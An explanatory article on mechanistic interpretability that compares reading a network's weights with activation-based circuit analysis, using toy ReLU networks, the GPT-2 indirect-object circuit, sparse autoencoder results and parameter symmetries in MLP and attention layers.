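# Reading neural networks from their weights: what the weights can and cannot reveal, compared with circuit analysis

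## What is the difference between reading weights and tracing a circuit?

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable constants, called weights or parameters. Training sets the weights, which do not change afterwards. Together with the architecture, the fixed plan of multiplications, additions and other simple operations, the weights determine the network's output for every possible input. They come with no explanation of the steps from input to output, and mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to work out those steps in terms a person can follow.

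Researchers can study a network's weights, which are the same for every input, or its activations, the internal numbers it computes while processing a particular input. Weight-based interpretability relies mainly on the weights, so that the explanation does not depend on a choice of inputs. In circuit analysis, as most researchers now practise it, they start from a behaviour, pick inputs that show it, and measure and alter activations to find the components responsible. The two approaches overlap a good deal, and researchers who read weights were the first to use the word "circuit".

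### A network small enough to read

Take a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each of them 0 or 1, and one output, y. Between them sit two neurons, h₁ and h₂:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

y = h₁ − 2h₂

Each neuron computes a weighted sum, called its pre-activation, and then applies ReLU (rectified linear unit), a nonlinearity that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The weights are the coefficients in these three lines, mostly unwritten 1s, plus the constant −1. The activations are the values of h₁ and h₂ for a given input.

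| x₁ | x₂ | h₁ | h₂ | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The output is 1 when exactly one input is on. A reader can work this out from the weights without filling in the table. h₁ counts the inputs that are on, h₂ is positive only when both are on, and the −2 cancels the count in that case. The reader can also use the weights to calculate the output for inputs that nobody has tried. For example, if x₁ is 3 and x₂ is 0, the output is 3 − 4 = −1.

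Suppose someone tracing a circuit only has examples in which at most one of the two inputs is on. Ablating h₂, which means setting it to zero, changes nothing because h₂ is already zero on these examples. Ablating h₁ makes the output collapse. She concludes that the circuit is h₁ alone, and this circuit reproduces the network's output perfectly on her examples. But it leaves out h₂, which matters when both inputs are on. In that case, her circuit gives 2 and the network gives 0.

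Reading the weights also has a limitation, because they contain no record of the input distribution (which inputs the network receives and how often). The −2 is the largest weight in the network, but it never affects the output if x₁ and x₂ are never on together.

Language models such as GPT-3 are transformers, which contain many much larger versions of this arrangement. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it keeps a vector called the residual stream, which starts out representing the token itself. Each layer computes something from the stream and adds the result to it. After the last layer, one more matrix turns the stream into a score for each possible next token.

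Two sorts of layer alternate. An MLP layer (for multilayer perceptron) is the toy network scaled up: weighted sums of the stream, a nonlinearity, and weighted sums back into the stream, at each token position separately. It typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. An attention layer consists of attention heads, which move information from one token's position to another's. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, rewrote the head in a form that makes its two jobs separate. Call the head's four weight matrices Q, K, V and O (query, key, value and output). How strongly position i attends to position j depends on the score

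xᵢᵀ QᵀK xⱼ

where xᵢ and xⱼ are the residual-stream vectors at the two positions. A function called softmax turns the scores into proportions that add up to one. What the head then copies from position j is OV xⱼ, in that proportion. So the QK product fixes where the head attends and the OV product fixes what it copies. The attention pattern changes with every input, while the two matrix products that produce it never do.

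Because the stream is a running sum, an early layer also has a direct linear effect on a much later one. This effect is the product of the matrix the early layer uses to write to the stream and the matrix the later layer uses to read from it. Elhage and colleagues call this product a virtual weight.

In the toy network, h₂ represents "both inputs are on". A property of the input that a network represents in this way is called a feature. A feature can be represented by a single neuron or by a direction, which is a weighted combination of neurons. For example, h₁ − 2h₂ represents "exactly one input is on". Researchers have not agreed on a stricter definition. In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, Olah (2022) objects to "articulable property of the input" because it excludes features that humans don't understand, and to "any function of the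 input" because it includes arbitrary mixtures, such as one of cars and cats.

### How the word "circuit" changed its meaning

The term "circuit" comes from work on image classifiers. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) defined a circuit as a set of features and the weighted edges between them in the original network. According to its glossary, the number on an edge is the weight between two neurons or, for two directions, the result of multiplying the weight matrix by both. By this definition, h₂, y and the weight of −2 between them form a tiny circuit. The essay opened a series in the journal Distill, whose contributors set out to study the vision model InceptionV1, which has roughly 10,000 neurons, one neuron and one connection at a time. Olah and colleagues wrote that someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what will change when the weights change.

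The best-known comparison for this programme comes from a later article in the series, *Visualizing Weights* (Voss, Cammarata and colleagues, 2021), which likened understanding a network to reverse engineering a large compiled program that a computer can execute but a person can't read. The weights are the compiled instructions. Voss and colleagues also remarked that a neuroscientist's wiring diagram of a brain shows only which connections exist, and that neuroscientists would very much like to know the strengths of those connections, which people studying artificial networks already have but mostly ignored. In a 2022 note, Olah added that the architecture corresponds to the machine that runs the program, the activations to its memory, and a neuron or feature direction to a variable.

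Reading weights is attractive because a program's code is a finite description of what it does on an unmanageable number of inputs, and the weights are finite too. But an instruction like y = x + 5 means nothing to someone who doesn't know what x and y are, and Olah says a weight likewise has a meaning only once one understands the activations at both ends of it. A person reverse engineering software also has to work out what the variables are, but can usually count on each byte of memory holding one thing. Neurons often don't represent just one thing. So even the people who proposed reading weights didn't expect the weights to be enough by themselves, outside some special cases.

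Circuit research then moved to language models, where researchers started from a behaviour and looked for the parts of the model that produce it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, lists among the landmarks the work on induction heads, which continue a repeated pattern, and the circuit for indirect object identification, the task of working out which of two people named in a sentence is receiving something. The definition of a circuit came to reflect this focus on behaviour. *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery* (2025) defines a circuit as the smallest subgraph of the model that reproduces its behaviour on a given task, with edges that specify flows of information.

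An edge in the 2020 definition is a number stored in the network, whereas an edge in the later definition is a route along which activations pass, and researchers decide whether to include it by interfering with it and seeing what happens on the task. According to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), most methods for finding such circuits depend on activation patching, which swaps a component's activation for the value it takes on a different input. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) reports that researchers first patched by hand, then automated the search through the model's graph, then replaced the many runs with a gradient-based approximation that takes less compute, and most recently drew graphs for single prompts.

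The test for success also changed. *Understanding Verbatim Memorization* counts a circuit as faithful if the model keeps its performance on the task when everything outside the circuit is corrupted. This test is weaker than full faithfulness, which requires an explanation to match how the network computes its output. The one-neuron circuit for the toy network passes the weaker test on the inputs used to find it.

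Much the same happened to the name of the field. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, trace "mechanistic interpretability" to Olah, who coined it to set circuits apart from saliency methods, the then-dominant technique of highlighting the pixels that mattered to a classifier. In the Circuits series it meant explaining neurons "in terms of their weights". Saphra and Wiegreffe find four meanings in use by 2024:

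- research that establishes causal mechanisms inside the network
- any research on a model's internals, whether activations or weights
- whatever a particular community of researchers produces
- interpretability research in general

Their description of a "circuit" shows how completely the term's meaning had changed. They describe it as a group of components that closely replicates the full model's performance on a narrow task. They cite *Zoom In* for this alongside the later work, but the definition in *Zoom In* mentions neither a task nor performance.

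The older sense of "circuit" is still used alongside the newer one, which often causes confusion. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) defines circuits as "features linked by weights", and *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*, on Neel Nanda's website, describes the field as starting from the learned weights. The practice of reading weights has also continued. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) follow it from the Circuits series through Elhage and colleagues to 2024 studies of MLP layers with a simplified nonlinearity. They also note that a circuit shows only what some weights do for one task on one set of inputs, and that the same weights may do something else in another circuit.

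### Three kinds of study that pass for one

Work that advertises itself as weight-based differs a lot in how much it owes to data.

In the strictest kind of weight reading, nobody runs the network. Elhage and colleagues took a transformer with a single attention layer and no MLP layers, multiplied its matrices together from input tokens to output tokens, and judged from the eigenvalues of the products that 10 of the 12 heads were mainly copying. They did not have to label any hidden units, because the inputs and outputs of the calculation are tokens. This is a special case, and the method does not work in general for models with MLP layers. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026), a more recent and rather extreme example, gives a language model another network's weights as text and no means of running that network. It describes the task as "closer to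 reading a program than to observing a computation".

More often, researchers label the units by watching activations and only then read the weights between them. In *Zoom In*, for example, Olah and colleagues identified curve detectors partly from the images that made the neurons fire, then found a curve-detection algorithm in the weights connecting earlier curve detectors to later ones. The labels therefore depend on which inputs the researchers looked at, even though the weights are the same for all inputs. Olah and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence does not fully rule out some other, rare stimulus that also makes the neurons fire. A description of the circuit in terms of curves would be wrong for such a stimulus.

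It isn't always obvious whether a method reads only the weights. WeightLens also relies on activations, although *Circuit Insights* (Golimblevskaia, Jain et al., 2025) presents it as independent of any dataset. It describes the units of a transcoder, a wide and sparse substitute trained to reproduce what an MLP layer does, by looking for unusually large weights between those units and the vocabulary. Training the transcoder requires activations from real text, and the last step of WeightLens runs the candidate tokens through the model and discards those that fail to activate the unit. This check is sensible, and *Circuit Insights* acknowledges that much of a transformer's behaviour depends on context and cannot be explained from the weights alone.

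A third group combines the weights with statistics of the data, because a unit's average effect depends on both. In the toy network, h₂ contributes its activation, which depends on the input, multiplied by the fixed weight −2. Its average contribution is −0.5 if the four input combinations are equally common, and 0 if both inputs are never on together. Golimblevskaia and colleagues write the influence of one transcoder unit on another as the same kind of product, and they describe a measure called TWERA (target-weighted expected residual attribution) that averages these contributions over a dataset. The averages often differ substantially from the raw weights, and a different dataset could give different averages.

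### From the weights to the mechanism

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) divides reverse engineering into decomposing the network into parts, describing what each part does, and checking the descriptions. Having the weights completes none of these steps, and doesn't even settle what the parts are. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) points out that a network's parameters amount to one long vector with no obvious division into pieces. In the researchers' view, the field has learned a lot about what networks represent but rather little about how the parameters and nonlinearities compute with those representations.

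A network's weights and architecture determine its output on every input, including inputs nobody will ever try. Researchers who have both can inspect every number and still not know the mechanism that produces the output.

It is hard to tell how a network computes from its weights alone, for three reasons. First, different weights can compute the same function. For example, doubling the weights into a ReLU unit and halving the weights out of it changes nothing in the network's output. Second, the effect of a nonlinearity depends on its input, which the weights alone don't determine. Third, a network can represent more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions, which is called superposition, so a single weight can take part in many unrelated connections.

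## Why study weights rather than activations, or the reverse?

Most research on how language models work starts from activations. A researcher can feed the model a sentence, record every component's activations, change one of them and see how the output changes, without first having to understand the weights. The standard technique is activation patching, and its best-known product is a circuit in GPT-2 small, a model with 124 million weights.

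### Activation patching, step by step

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small performs indirect object identification (IOI). Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should predict "Mary", the indirect object, rather than "John", the subject. They filled 15 sentence templates with random names, places and objects, and measured success by the logit difference, which is the model's score for the indirect object minus its score for the subject. The difference averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences, and the indirect object scored higher in 99.3% of them.

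Patching also needs a sentence without the information that the task depends on. Wang and colleagues swapped in three unrelated names, which gives something like "When Alice and Tom went to the store, Sarah gave a drink to". The grammar is the same, but no name repeats, so nothing singles out one of them as the answer. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* describes the procedure as three runs of the model:

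1. Run the model on the original sentence and save all the activations.
2. Run it on the altered sentence and save those as well.
3. Run it on the original sentence again, but give one component the activation it had on the altered sentence, and let everything downstream compute as usual.

If the logit difference falls in the third run, the component was carrying information needed for the right answer. Researchers also patch in the other direction, restoring one original activation during a run on the altered sentence to see whether it is enough to bring back the right answer.

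An attention head can affect the output directly or through later heads, and simple patching mixes the two effects. Wang and colleagues separated them with a variant called path patching, which holds the other attention heads at their original values so that the change reaches only a chosen destination. Working backwards from the output, they found three late heads with a large positive effect on the logit difference. These heads attend to "Mary" and copy what they attend to, so the researchers named them name movers. Four earlier heads, called S-inhibition heads, make the name movers attend less to "John". The S-inhibition heads rely on other heads that detect that "John" has already appeared.

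The researchers then asked what the S-inhibition heads pass on: which name to avoid, or which position in the sentence to avoid. They patched in activations from sentences that changed one kind of information and kept the other. The resulting logit difference was close to

2.31p + 0.99t

Here p is 1 if the information about position is correct and −1 if it is reversed. t is 1 if the information about the name is correct, 0 if the name is random, and −1 if it is reversed. Position has more than twice as much effect as the name. With both reversed, the formula gives −3.30 and the measured value was −3.16, so the model's output favored "John" almost as strongly as it had favored "Mary".

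The finished circuit contains 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. To test it, Wang and colleagues replaced the activations of the other heads with averages taken over the three-name sentences, but left the MLP layers in place. The logit difference was then 3.10, or 87% of the full model's. The 26 heads don't do the task by themselves, since the model fails at it when all the MLP layers except the first are knocked out.

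### What the circuit leaves open

These experiments show that, on sentences of this kind, changing certain heads changes the answer in specific ways. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because the researchers intervened, but it does not yet explain how GPT-2 small identifies indirect objects.

The account has gaps even on the original sentences. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all the name movers at once, the logit difference dropped by only 5% because other heads compensated. They added eight of these backup heads to the circuit and tested whether it was complete. In a complete circuit, knocking out a set of heads should have about the same effect as knocking out the same heads in the full model. This held for randomly chosen heads, but a search for the worst case found sets whose removal left the logit differences of the circuit and the full model up to 3.09 apart, which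 is 87% of the original logit difference.

According to Wang and colleagues, the circuit finds the names in the sentence, discards any that repeat, and outputs the one that is left. This procedure has no answer if both names repeat. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) tested such a case in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* by adding "Mary was happy" before John hands over the drink. The full model still preferred "Mary", with a logit difference of 2.118, and the circuit's logit difference was higher, at 2.722. With a third "Mary", the model's fell to 1.227 while the circuit's rose to 3.174.

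A circuit that does the task much better than the model is not a faithful description of the model. Nainani and colleagues traced the discrepancy to the ablation, which cuts the heads that detect repetition off from every word except the second "John". These heads can then signal only that "John" repeats, so the circuit is almost certain to choose "Mary". In the full model, one of the S-inhibition heads divides its attention between the second "John" and the second "Mary". When the researchers looked for new circuits on the new sentences, they found all the same heads with some extra connections. Wang and colleagues had also tried sentences that mention the indirect object twice. They found that the full model then predicted the subject over the indirect object 23% of the time and that the S-inhibition heads also attended to the second mention, but they did not run the circuit on these sentences.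 Their circuit had the right heads but lacked some connections because they had traced the connections on sentences in which "Mary" appears only once. The one-neuron circuit for the toy network failed in the same way.

GPT-2 uses more than one circuit even for ordinary IOI sentences. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, traced a separate circuit for each sentence and found that the circuits depend heavily on the order of the names.

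The 87% score also depends on how the researchers tested the circuit. Wang and colleagues specified it as a set of connections but ablated whole heads to evaluate it. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) uses the IOI circuit as a case study and finds that such scores are highly sensitive to the choice of ablation. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, keeping every outgoing connection of a circuit's components, rather than only the circuit's own connections, raised the apparent accuracy on a sequence-copying task by up to 85 percentage points.

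Finally, the same heads also have roles in other tasks. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) argues that part of the IOI circuit is a more general procedure for copying one item from a list of options. Researchers knew induction heads for continuing repeated patterns, then found that in the IOI circuit they mark where "John" first appeared. Patching on more tasks can reveal more of a head's roles, but it can't show that the list is complete. A head's weights are the same in all of its roles, including those nobody has looked for, which is a large part of the appeal of reading weights.

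### Patterns that the network never uses

To decide what to patch, many researchers now begin by breaking a layer's activations into directions that a person can interpret. Their usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that learns to rebuild the activations from a large dictionary of directions, using only a few at a time. Some interpretability researchers argue that this is likely to find features of the activations rather than features of the model. Activations are transformed inputs, and inputs contain many patterns that the network may never use.

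Suppose a network receives two numbers, x and y, and every pair it ever receives lies on a circle of radius 1. The network computes

u = ReLU(x), v = ReLU(y), output = u + 2v

If a researcher plots u against v, the points where both inputs are positive form a quarter circle. A sparse autoencoder with enough directions might devote one to each short stretch of the arc, and each would be easy to describe. But the weights show that the network does not use the circle, because u depends only on x, v depends only on y, and the output is a fixed weighted sum of u and v. The same sum gives an output of 3 when x and y are both 1, which is off the circle.

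A second example concerns patterns that the network itself creates. Suppose a layer has to compute x² for x between 0 and 1. ReLU neurons produce only straight lines with a bend, so the layer has to approximate the curve with several of them. Ten will do it:

hₖ = ReLU(x − k/10), for k = 0, 1, …, 9

output = 0.1h₀ + 0.2(h₁ + h₂ + … + h₉)

At x = 0.5 the first five activations are 0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the rest are zero. The output is 0.05 + 0.2 × 1.0 = 0.25, which is correct, and the error is never more than 0.0025 for any input. The activation space has ten dimensions, but only one direction in it affects the output, the one given by the output weights (0.1, 0.2, …, 0.2). The activations can vary in nine other independent directions without changing the output, for example by raising h₂ and lowering h₃ by the same amount.

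The important direction is hard to identify from the activations. If x is spread evenly between 0 and 1, h₀ varies about 16 times as much as h₉, but h₀'s output weight is half as large. A method that looks for the directions of greatest variation will therefore emphasise the wrong neurons.

In this small case, anyone can read the answer off the output weights. It would be much harder in a layer of, say, 40,000 neurons that computes 80,000 such functions at once, each spread over ten neurons. The functions would have to share neurons, and the important directions would be mixed with many by-products of the computation, some of which might well look interpretable.

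Three experiments give evidence of how much this happens in practice. If sparse autoencoders mostly pick up patterns in text, they should find interpretable features even in a network that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained them on Pythia language models of various sizes and on copies with random weights. They had another language model describe each feature, then scored how well it could use the description to recognise the words that activate the feature. In many settings, features of the random networks scored about as well as those of the trained ones. But features of the random networks tended to respond to one or a few particular tokens, while those of the trained networks became less tied to single tokens in later layers. So a good score is poor evidence that a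 feature reflects something the network learned, though plenty of features in trained networks may still do so.

The choice of features is also partly arbitrary. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders on the same layer of the language model Llama 3 8B, changing only the random starting values. Only 30% of the features were shared across runs. If the autoencoders were recovering a fixed list of the model's own features, the runs should have agreed much more.

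A small experiment on IOI shows how a feature can mislead. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, counted an answer as right only if GPT-2 small continued with the correct name, which is stricter than asking whether it prefers that name to one other. The model got 79.7% of 300 sentences right. The feature that best distinguished the failures was labelled "cryptographic keys", but it was responding to sentences in which somebody hands over "the keys". The model failed on 42 of those 45 sentences and on 19 of the other 255. Removing the feature from the residual stream did not help, although this pattern might suggest that the feature interferes with the task. Accuracy on the 45 sentences went from 6.7% to 4.4%. The researchers tried this at only one layer, and a different feature usually came top when they used different random samples of sentences.

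These results support the fairly narrow claim that finding a pattern in the activations doesn't show that the network uses it. They are a good reason to distrust a list of features obtained from one layer in isolation, but a much weaker objection to patching, which tests whether the network uses something. In the circle example, a researcher could replace u with its value from a different input. The pair (u, v) would leave the circle, but the output would still be u + 2v, so she would learn that the circle was irrelevant.

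Patching works less well on the ten neurons. Suppose she runs the layer on x = 0.5 but gives h₄ the value it has at x = 0.9. The output goes from 0.25 to 0.33. This shows that h₄ affects the output, but she can't tell from it that the layer squares its input. For that she needs to know how the neurons combine, which the output weights determine.

The researchers who make this argument don't consider it decisive, and they concede that there are good reasons to prefer activations. The main one is that activations have far fewer dimensions. GPT-2 small's residual stream has 768 numbers at each token position, while the model has 124 million weights, and looking for structure gets harder very quickly as the number of dimensions goes up. The researchers hope to split the weights directly into separate mechanisms, without first choosing features.

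### What do the inputs stand for?

One reply is that size isn't the only reason to study activations, or even the most important. Someone who knew everything about the weights of a classifier that separates A from B couldn't tell whether it was safe without also knowing what A and B are, because the same weights could be safe on one problem and unsafe on another.

The toy network, whose output is 1 when exactly one input is on, illustrates this. If its inputs are the switches at either end of a corridor, it works well as a lighting controller. But suppose x₁ means that the guard on a saw is in place, x₂ means that the operator's hands are clear of the blade, and an output of 1 starts the saw. With the same weights, the network now starts the saw only when exactly one of the two safety conditions has failed.

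The reply is right that nobody can judge safety from the weights alone, but this doesn't clearly favour activations. A log of the saw controller's activations showing h₁ = 2 and h₂ = 1 is no more informative than the weights to someone who doesn't know what the inputs stand for. In either case, the meaning comes from outside the network. The advantage of working with activations is that the researcher has chosen the inputs and generally knows what they are about. Wang and colleagues knew which word was the indirect object because they had written the sentences.

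The weights of a language model are somewhat easier to interpret because its inputs and outputs are tokens, as they were for Elhage and colleagues' copying heads. But the units in the middle of a deep network have no ready-made labels. Labels taken from activations aren't always reliable either. For example, a feature labeled "cryptographic keys" was active when one character handed another the keys.

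The inputs that actually arrive also matter. In a workshop where the guard is always in place and hands are always clear, the saw controller always outputs 0 and nobody gets hurt. Tests on records from that workshop would find nothing wrong, but a reader who knew what the inputs meant could see the danger in the weights before it caused an accident. So the argument from meaning supports finding out about the inputs, but it is a rather bad reason to look only at those that have arrived so far.

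Neither approach helps much in finding what a network lacks. If the saw controller should take account of a child standing nearby but has no input for it, no weight or activation represents the child. Only someone who already knows that such a controller should have this input can notice the omission.

### Do the two approaches compete?

Weights and activations are often useful for different questions. Someone who wants to know why the model chose "Mary" in a given sentence needs the activations, because the weights are the same for every sentence. But running the model can't rule out a behaviour on all inputs, since there are far too many to try. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, "even on arbitrary inputs", or to achieve other practical goals. The IOI circuit isn't enough to predict behaviour on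 arbitrary inputs, as the sentences with two Marys showed, but the weights do contain enough information to do so.

The approaches do compete when both support claims about what a component does in general, and each can then check the other. To check that the name movers copy names, Wang and colleagues took the model's internal representation of a name after the first MLP layer and multiplied it by a head's OV product and then by the output matrix. This gives the words that the head would promote if it attended entirely to that name. For each of the three name movers, the name itself was among the top five words more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The calculation uses activations to represent the names, but it doesn't depend on where the head attended in an IOI sentence. It is therefore better evidence that these heads copy names generally than any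 amount of patching on the original templates. Wang and colleagues said they had not had time to run similar checks on the weights of the other heads.

More recent methods build the combination in from the start. Attribution graphs, which chart how units influence one another on a single prompt, are one example. The method of Franco and colleagues is another, and it makes the division of labour easy to see. They split a head's QK product into a sum of simple pieces, each with a strength σₖ and a pair of directions uₖ and vₖ. The score that decides how strongly position i attends to position j then becomes

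Σₖ σₖ (xᵢ · uₖ)(vₖ · xⱼ)

The weights fix the directions and their strengths, and so fix every channel through which earlier components could influence where this head attends. The activations xᵢ and xⱼ determine how much each channel carries on a particular sentence. Franco and colleagues look for a small set of contributions whose removal would stop the head from attending where it did. Most contributions involved a single pair of directions. In an automated test, 63% of the contributions in GPT-2 small had a short description that held up on other text, compared with 31% in the larger model Gemma-2 2B.

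## Which properties of the weights are arbitrary?

Franco and colleagues decomposed the product of the query and key matrices (QK) rather than either matrix alone. Only the product affects where a head attends, and infinitely many pairs of matrices have the same product. Someone who studied only the query matrix could find a striking pattern unrelated to what the head does.

A parameter symmetry is a change to the weights that leaves the network's output the same for every input. Write f(x; θ) for the output that a network with weights θ gives on input x. Lim, Putterman and colleagues (2024), in *The Empirical Impact of Neural Parameter Symmetries, or Lack Thereof*, define a symmetry as a map φ from weights to weights such that

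f(x; φ(θ)) = f(x; θ)

for all x and θ. The survey by Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, also covers weaker versions, in which the output stays the same only on some inputs. The symmetries below hold for all inputs, so researchers can derive them from the architecture without any data.

### Order, scale and sign

Suppose a layer computes W₂σ(W₁x). W₁ holds the weights into its n neurons, W₂ holds the weights out of them, and σ is a nonlinearity such as ReLU, which acts on each neuron separately. Multiplying W₁ by a permutation matrix P puts the neurons in a different order, and multiplying W₂ by Pᵀ compensates:

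W₂Pᵀσ(PW₁x) = W₂PᵀPσ(W₁x) = W₂σ(W₁x)

The first step works because σ acts on each neuron in the same way, so reordering the neurons before or after applying σ gives the same result. The second works because PᵀP is the identity matrix. A layer of n neurons therefore has n! equivalent orderings. Each MLP layer in GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons, so its number of equivalent orderings has more than 9,000 digits.

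The order of neurons within a layer hardly matters when reading a single network, because a neuron's number is only a name, but it matters a lot when comparing two networks weight by weight. Swapping h₁ and h₂ in the toy network leaves its function unchanged. But if the swapped weights are averaged with the original ones, both neurons become ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 0.5), both output weights become −0.5, and the output is never positive. Lim and colleagues built networks without this symmetry by fixing some of each neuron's weights at random constants, in a different pattern for each neuron. Averaging two separately trained networks of this kind worked much better than averaging two standard ones, and the result was sometimes as good as the originals. So reordering probably accounts for a good part of the apparent difference between separately trained networks.

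ReLU has a further symmetry because ReLU(cz) = c ReLU(z) for any positive c. You can multiply a neuron's input weights and bias by c and divide its output weights by c without changing the network's output. This doesn't work for negative c, since ReLU(−2) is 0 while −ReLU(2) is −2. Tanh has no scaling symmetry, but tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), so you can flip the signs of a neuron's bias and all its input and output weights. A layer of n tanh neurons therefore has 2ⁿ equivalent choices of sign for each ordering of the neurons.

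Which properties are arbitrary therefore depends on the nonlinearity. GPT-2 uses GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (Theus, Cabodi and colleagues, 2025) finds that reordering the neurons is the only way to change a GELU layer's weights without changing its function. The overall size of the weights into a neuron is arbitrary for ReLU, but in GPT-2 it is a real property of the function because it determines how sharply the neuron's response bends.

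### One function, two sets of weights

Take a network with one input and two neurons:

f(x) = 2 ReLU(3x + 1) − ReLU(x)

Multiply the first neuron's input weight and bias by 10 and divide its output weight by 10:

f(x) = 0.2 ReLU(30x + 10) − ReLU(x)

| | First neuron, original | First neuron, rescaled | Second neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input weight | 3 | 30 | 1 |
| Output weight | 2 | 0.2 | −1 |
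| Activation at x = 1 | 4 | 40 | 1 |
| Position of the kink | −1/3 | −1/3 | 0 |
| Change of slope at the kink | 6 | 6 | −1 |
| Output at x = 1 without this neuron | −1 | −1 | 8 |

Ranking the neurons by the size of their output weights puts the first neuron on top in the original network and the second on top in the rescaled one, although both networks compute the same function.

Rescaling a neuron doesn't change the location of its kink, which is the point where it switches on, or the change in slope there. The first neuron's kink is where 3x + 1 = 0, which is also where 30x + 10 = 0. The slope there increases by the input weight times the output weight, which is 6 whether the weights are 3 and 2 or 30 and 0.2. A graph of the function shows both the kink and the change in slope, since it is flat up to −1/3, rises with slope 6 up to 0, and then continues with slope 5. Rescaling also preserves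 both properties in a layer with many inputs, where the kink becomes the boundary w · x + b = 0, with input weights w and bias b, and the change in slope becomes the product of the output weights and the input weights.

The table also shows that using activations instead of weights doesn't solve the problem. The first neuron's activation at x = 1 is 4 in one version and 40 in the other, so a claim that one ReLU neuron fires more strongly than another can be as arbitrary as a claim about its output weight. Ablation does better, because removing the first neuron changes the output at x = 1 from 7 to −1 in both versions.

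### Attention heads

Attention heads have a much larger symmetry. In the attention score xᵢᵀQᵀKxⱼ, take any invertible matrix M of the right size, and replace K with MK and Q with (M⁻¹)ᵀQ. The new product is

QᵀM⁻¹MK = QᵀK

so the head attends exactly where it did before. The same goes for what it copies. Replacing V with NV and O with ON⁻¹, for any invertible N, leaves OV as it was. In GPT-2 small, M and N each have 64 × 64 = 4,096 entries. Of the 196,608 numbers in a head's four matrices, this makes 8,192 redundant.

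The neurons in an MLP layer can't be mixed this way because a nonlinearity acts on each one separately, so it makes sense to ask what a particular neuron does. No such nonlinearity acts between Q and K, so a single dimension of a head's queries is no more special than any weighted combination of the dimensions, and it doesn't make sense to ask what that one dimension does.

*Equivariant Neural Functional Networks for Transformers* (Tran, Vo and colleagues, 2024) proved that an attention layer's function determines the QK and OV products of every head, up to the order of the heads. The proof assumes that the products have full rank and that no two heads have the same QK product. Two heads with the same QK product would attend to the same positions, so the layer's function would depend only on the sum of their OV products, and different pairs of OV products with the same sum would give the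 same function.

Many newer models, including the Llama family, leave less freedom in Q and K because they use rotary position embeddings (RoPE). RoPE groups the dimensions of a head into pairs, treats each pair as a plane, and rotates queries and keys in each plane by an angle proportional to the token's position. Each plane turns at its own speed. The score becomes

xᵢᵀQᵀR(j − i)Kxⱼ

where R(j − i) is the rotation for the distance between the two tokens. With M inserted, the middle of this expression is M⁻¹R(j − i)M, and it has to equal R(j − i) at every distance. M therefore can't mix planes that turn at different speeds. Within a plane it can rotate and rescale, but not reflect, since *FPTQuant* (2025) points out that reflections don't commute with rotations. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) works out that the number of free parameters drops to the dimension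 of the head. For a head with 64 dimensions, this means 64 instead of 4,096. According to *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (2026), V and O keep all their freedom.

RoPE thus makes more of the weights meaningful. Because M can't mix the planes, each plane's contribution to the QK product is fixed separately, and a reader can compare the fast-turning planes with the slow ones. But QᵀK alone now gives the score only for a token attending to its own position. *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone* (2026) therefore uses the products QᵀR(Δ)K, one for each distance Δ. Some models with RoPE also normalise their queries and keys with learned scales. *WUSH-KV* (2026) finds that this combination generally leaves only a choice of sign in each plane arbitrary.

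### Gated neurons and the residual stream

Newer models also tend to use a different MLP layer, called SwiGLU, in which each neuron has three weight vectors. The neuron adds

SiLU(g · x)(u · x)d

to the residual stream. Here g is the gate vector, u the up vector, d the down vector, and SiLU a smooth function much like GELU. Multiplying u by c and dividing d by c changes nothing. Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, allow any scale except zero, which includes negative ones. So the sign of d is arbitrary as well as its size. If d points towards the output direction for "Mary", an equivalent network has a d that points away from it and a u with the opposite sign. A reader who looks only at d can't tell whether the neuron promotes the word or suppresses it. The gate vector has no such freedom because SiLU(cz) is not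 c SiLU(z).

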